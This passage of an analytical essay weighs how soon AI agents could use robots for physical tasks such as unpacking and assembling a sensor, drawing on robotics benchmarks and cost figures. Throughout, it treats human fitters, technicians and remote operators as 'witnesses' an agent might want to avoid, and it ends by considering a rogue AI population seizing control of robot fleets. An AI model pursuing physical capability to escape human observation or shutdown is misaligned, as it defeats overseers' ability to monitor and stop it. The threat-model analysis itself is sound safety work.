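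Robotic assembly is much less advanced. For flat-pack furniture, the closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that held shelf planks in place while a person did all the screwing. The weather sensor's bracket needs a person or robot that can use a screwdriver.

Most demonstrations also use objects the robot has practised on. Rivière and Denain think the main thing separating demonstrations from useful work is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. Physical Intelligence's robot may have trained on the same locks it opened. Laundry is an exception, because the same company's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, also report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets fail at unfamiliar handling tasks. This is a problem for anyone ordering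 from several sellers, because one may send the bracket in a padded envelope and another may wrap the case in foam and tape.

Small error rates matter more in handling than in sorting, because a single object needs many movements. Suppose that unpacking and assembling a sensor takes 20 movements and the robot cannot retry any of them. At the 95% success rate claimed for Figure's package sorting, it would finish 36% of the sensors (0.95²⁰). At the 99.4% DYNA reports for napkin folding, it would finish 89%. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less, because an agent that has waited a week for a probe can wait another hour for the robot to plug it in.

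### Butter-Bench

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, built Butter-Bench to test how well language models can direct a robot. Many advanced robots use two AI systems, one to plan and another to turn the plan into movements. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the planning alone, so they chose a robot with wheels, a camera, a tray and no arms. The language model only had to pick simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo or sending a message.

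Each of six models tried each of six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find parcels left near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Tell which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
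| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete a whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robotics scored only 27%, partly because it kept responding with questions despite instructions not to.

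Many failures involved the hand-off. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived and set off for its charger six seconds later, before anybody could have taken it. Models also planned routes straight through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 got its 60% on the kitchen task mostly by luck, in the researchers' judgment, because failed attempts happened to make the robot drift around the corner. In earlier testing, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, and the robot went over the edge.

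The scores are rough because each model tried each task only five times. A score of 40% means two successes, and a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five attempts in about one set out of 20. Luck is a much less likely explanation for all six models failing, in all 30 attempts, to notice that the customer was missing. The human result for waiting is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 67%, 50% and 100% in different places. Some of the marking is harsh. For example, Claude suspected the right bag but failed because it got lost while trying to get a better look.

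All six models date from 2025. Andon Labs has since run Blueprint-Bench 2, in which AI agents turn photographs of a flat into a floor plan. The Aggregate Digest lists GPT-5.5 as the leader, with a score of 0.362 for how well its plans matched the real connections between rooms. Reading a layout is only part of a delivery, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 would deliver the butter.

### Newer models and better controls

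In *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic researchers Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had more recent language models control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. On a smaller set of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was.

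The models did far better when they supervised a controller, a separate AI system trained to move the arm. On familiar tasks, their supervision made performance slightly or much worse because they overruled the controller when it was right. But on three new tasks that the controller always failed, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Opening a box from an unfamiliar seller is more like the new tasks, so this supervision could be useful for it.

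The researchers also put models in charge of a real robot dog with a ready-made walking controller. No model completed one loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the glass. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the robot's way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin along until somebody stopped the robot.

Setting up a robot's software has become much easier. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with two teams of Anthropic employees who had no robotics expertise and had tried the same jobs in August 2025. On the four jobs that both teams finished, such as connecting to the robot dog's camera, the faster team took 181 minutes with help from an older Claude model. Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes by itself, but it couldn't control the robot well enough to bring back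 a beach ball.

### Weak software or weak bodies

Cotra expects better software to make the biggest difference to humanoid robots. In Asterisk, she points out that companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so better software would have many robots to control. Lee has doubts about the robots' bodies, starting with the hands. He says a robot can dance, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force.

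Having a person control the robot can separate the two explanations. If the person succeeds where the AI fails, the body was good enough. By that test, Butter-Bench supports Cotra, since people scored 95% with the same wheels and camera. Project Fetch does too, because a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the robot dog fetch the ball. But neither robot had hands, and the arm in the kitchen tests was simulated and couldn't wear out. These results are therefore better evidence about finding the parcel than about opening it.

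Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands skillfully. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Somebody tightening the sensor's bracket can feel a screw going in crooked before it is visible. Companies train many humanoids on videos of people working, which don't record what those people felt. Brooks says that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data" (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

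Brooks's argument makes the choice between software and hardware less clear-cut. A better hand would help little until somebody used it to collect data on touch, and software can't learn from data nobody has collected. Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, mentions the reply that robots could use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. CATL's 99% would be good evidence that robots can manage flexible cables without a human sense of touch, but it is the company's own figure for a job that hardly varies.

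Durability is a separate problem. Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. DYNA's laundry robots are the best evidence against him, because they folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. However, the company's figures don't include how often the robots needed repairs, and folding towels is much more uniform than most work.

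Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. An agent could similarly choose a sensor case that snaps together without screws, but it would have less control over how much tape the seller uses on the package.

### Starship's delivery robots

Lee's example of a product that worked well but spread slowly is Starship's delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries lunch along the pavement at about four miles an hour. He saw the robots at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects reliability, maintenance and thin profits all played a part.

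As of April 2026, Starship claimed more than 10 million deliveries by over 3,000 robots, at more than 300 locations in eight countries (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). A timeline from Starship Technologies lists cumulative totals of 7.1 million deliveries for 2024 and 9.6 million for 2025. The increase of 2.5 million was nearly twice the previous year's. For a fleet of 3,000, that is a little over two deliveries per robot per day, though the fleet was probably smaller for part of 2025.

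These figures fit Lee's description of slow spread, since the company was founded in 2014, but growth has recently sped up. For an agent that wants a single robot, slow spread matters mainly because a suitable robot and someone who can repair it are less likely to be nearby already. Starship's robots have no arms, so they replace the courier, but someone still has to take out the lunch.

### A month of mixed parcels

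The most convincing evidence that robots are getting close to replacing the hired person would be a robot that handled ordinary parcels from many sellers for several weeks with nobody in the room. It should open each parcel, check the contents against the order and do a simple assembly job. The testers should choose the parcels, keep them secret from the robot's maker, and publish every failure instead of the best hour of video.

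They should also count every time a person helps, including by remote control. If a robot handled 299 parcels without failing or receiving help, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1% for parcels of that kind. The hours people spent on repairs should be reported alongside that rate, because an agent whose robot opens parcels perfectly but needs repairs every week must still hire a technician.

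*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses both simulated and real robots, tests some of the necessary skills separately. These include precise insertion and, in eight tasks, applying skills from training to new goals. Rising scores on the real robots would be an early sign of progress, but they would give little evidence of durability, which takes weeks of work to measure.

### The first robot

Even if a robot passed this test, somebody would have to take delivery of it, unpack it, charge it and give it a room with power and an internet connection. The agent would therefore still need human help before it could use the robot. Project Fetch had the same problem on a small scale. Opus 4.7 set up the software in minutes, but a researcher had to plug the laptop into the robot dog first and approve the model's commands.

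Whether this is worth doing depends on how long the agent plans to use the robot. If set-up takes h hours of human work, the robot then saves r hours a week and needs m hours a week of repairs and other help, it has saved more labour than it cost after

h / (r − m)

weeks. With invented figures of 12 hours for set-up, five hours saved and one hour of help a week, that is three weeks. If m is as large as r, the robot never saves any labour. For a single weather sensor, the agent would do better to hire a fitter for the afternoon.

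Cost also favors hiring a person for small projects. Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500 and 1X's Neo at $20,000, or $500 a month to rent. For $500, an agent could hire one of Andon Market's shop workers, who can already open boxes, for about 21 hours.

A working robot could in principle unpack a second one, which would make later robots easier to add. Repairs are harder to do without a person. If a motor in the elbow fails, another robot would need to diagnose the fault, take the arm apart and fit a new motor, and assembly is among the things robots do worst. Until robots can make such repairs, the agent will still need a person after the first robot is running, though perhaps only for a few hours at a time.

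### Robots that somebody else has installed

An agent might avoid the start-up problem by using robots that other people have already unpacked. Amazon alone has more than a million robotic machines in its warehouses. But most have little autonomy, and even the advanced ones do narrow jobs. Vulcan can barely move from its spot, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch to each container it unloads. An agent that pays a fulfilment warehouse already benefits from such machines without controlling them, and taking control of one wouldn't help it build a weather sensor.

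Home robots are more promising because they are meant for many jobs. A firm that rents them out could deliver, set up and repair them, which would solve much of the start-up problem for a monthly fee. The agent would still need premises and a customer who can sign the rental contract. It would also depend on the firm's technicians, who would know where the robot was and could look around the room when they came to fix it.

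Remote control could cover the jobs that a robot can't do alone. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator. The operator could live anywhere, so an agent would have far more people to choose from than if it needed someone local. But the operator would see whatever the robot's cameras saw, and so would be a witness, as a hired fitter is. The agent could try to operate the robot itself, but the collision with the bin and the near miss with the glass door suggest that current models would need somebody watching.

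If capable robots become common in homes and workplaces, a rogue AI population that gained control of some would not need to have robots delivered. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring such a fleet might require sending people to many separate buildings. The robots' owners would still have some power, because they could stop charging or repairing a machine that misbehaved. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20.
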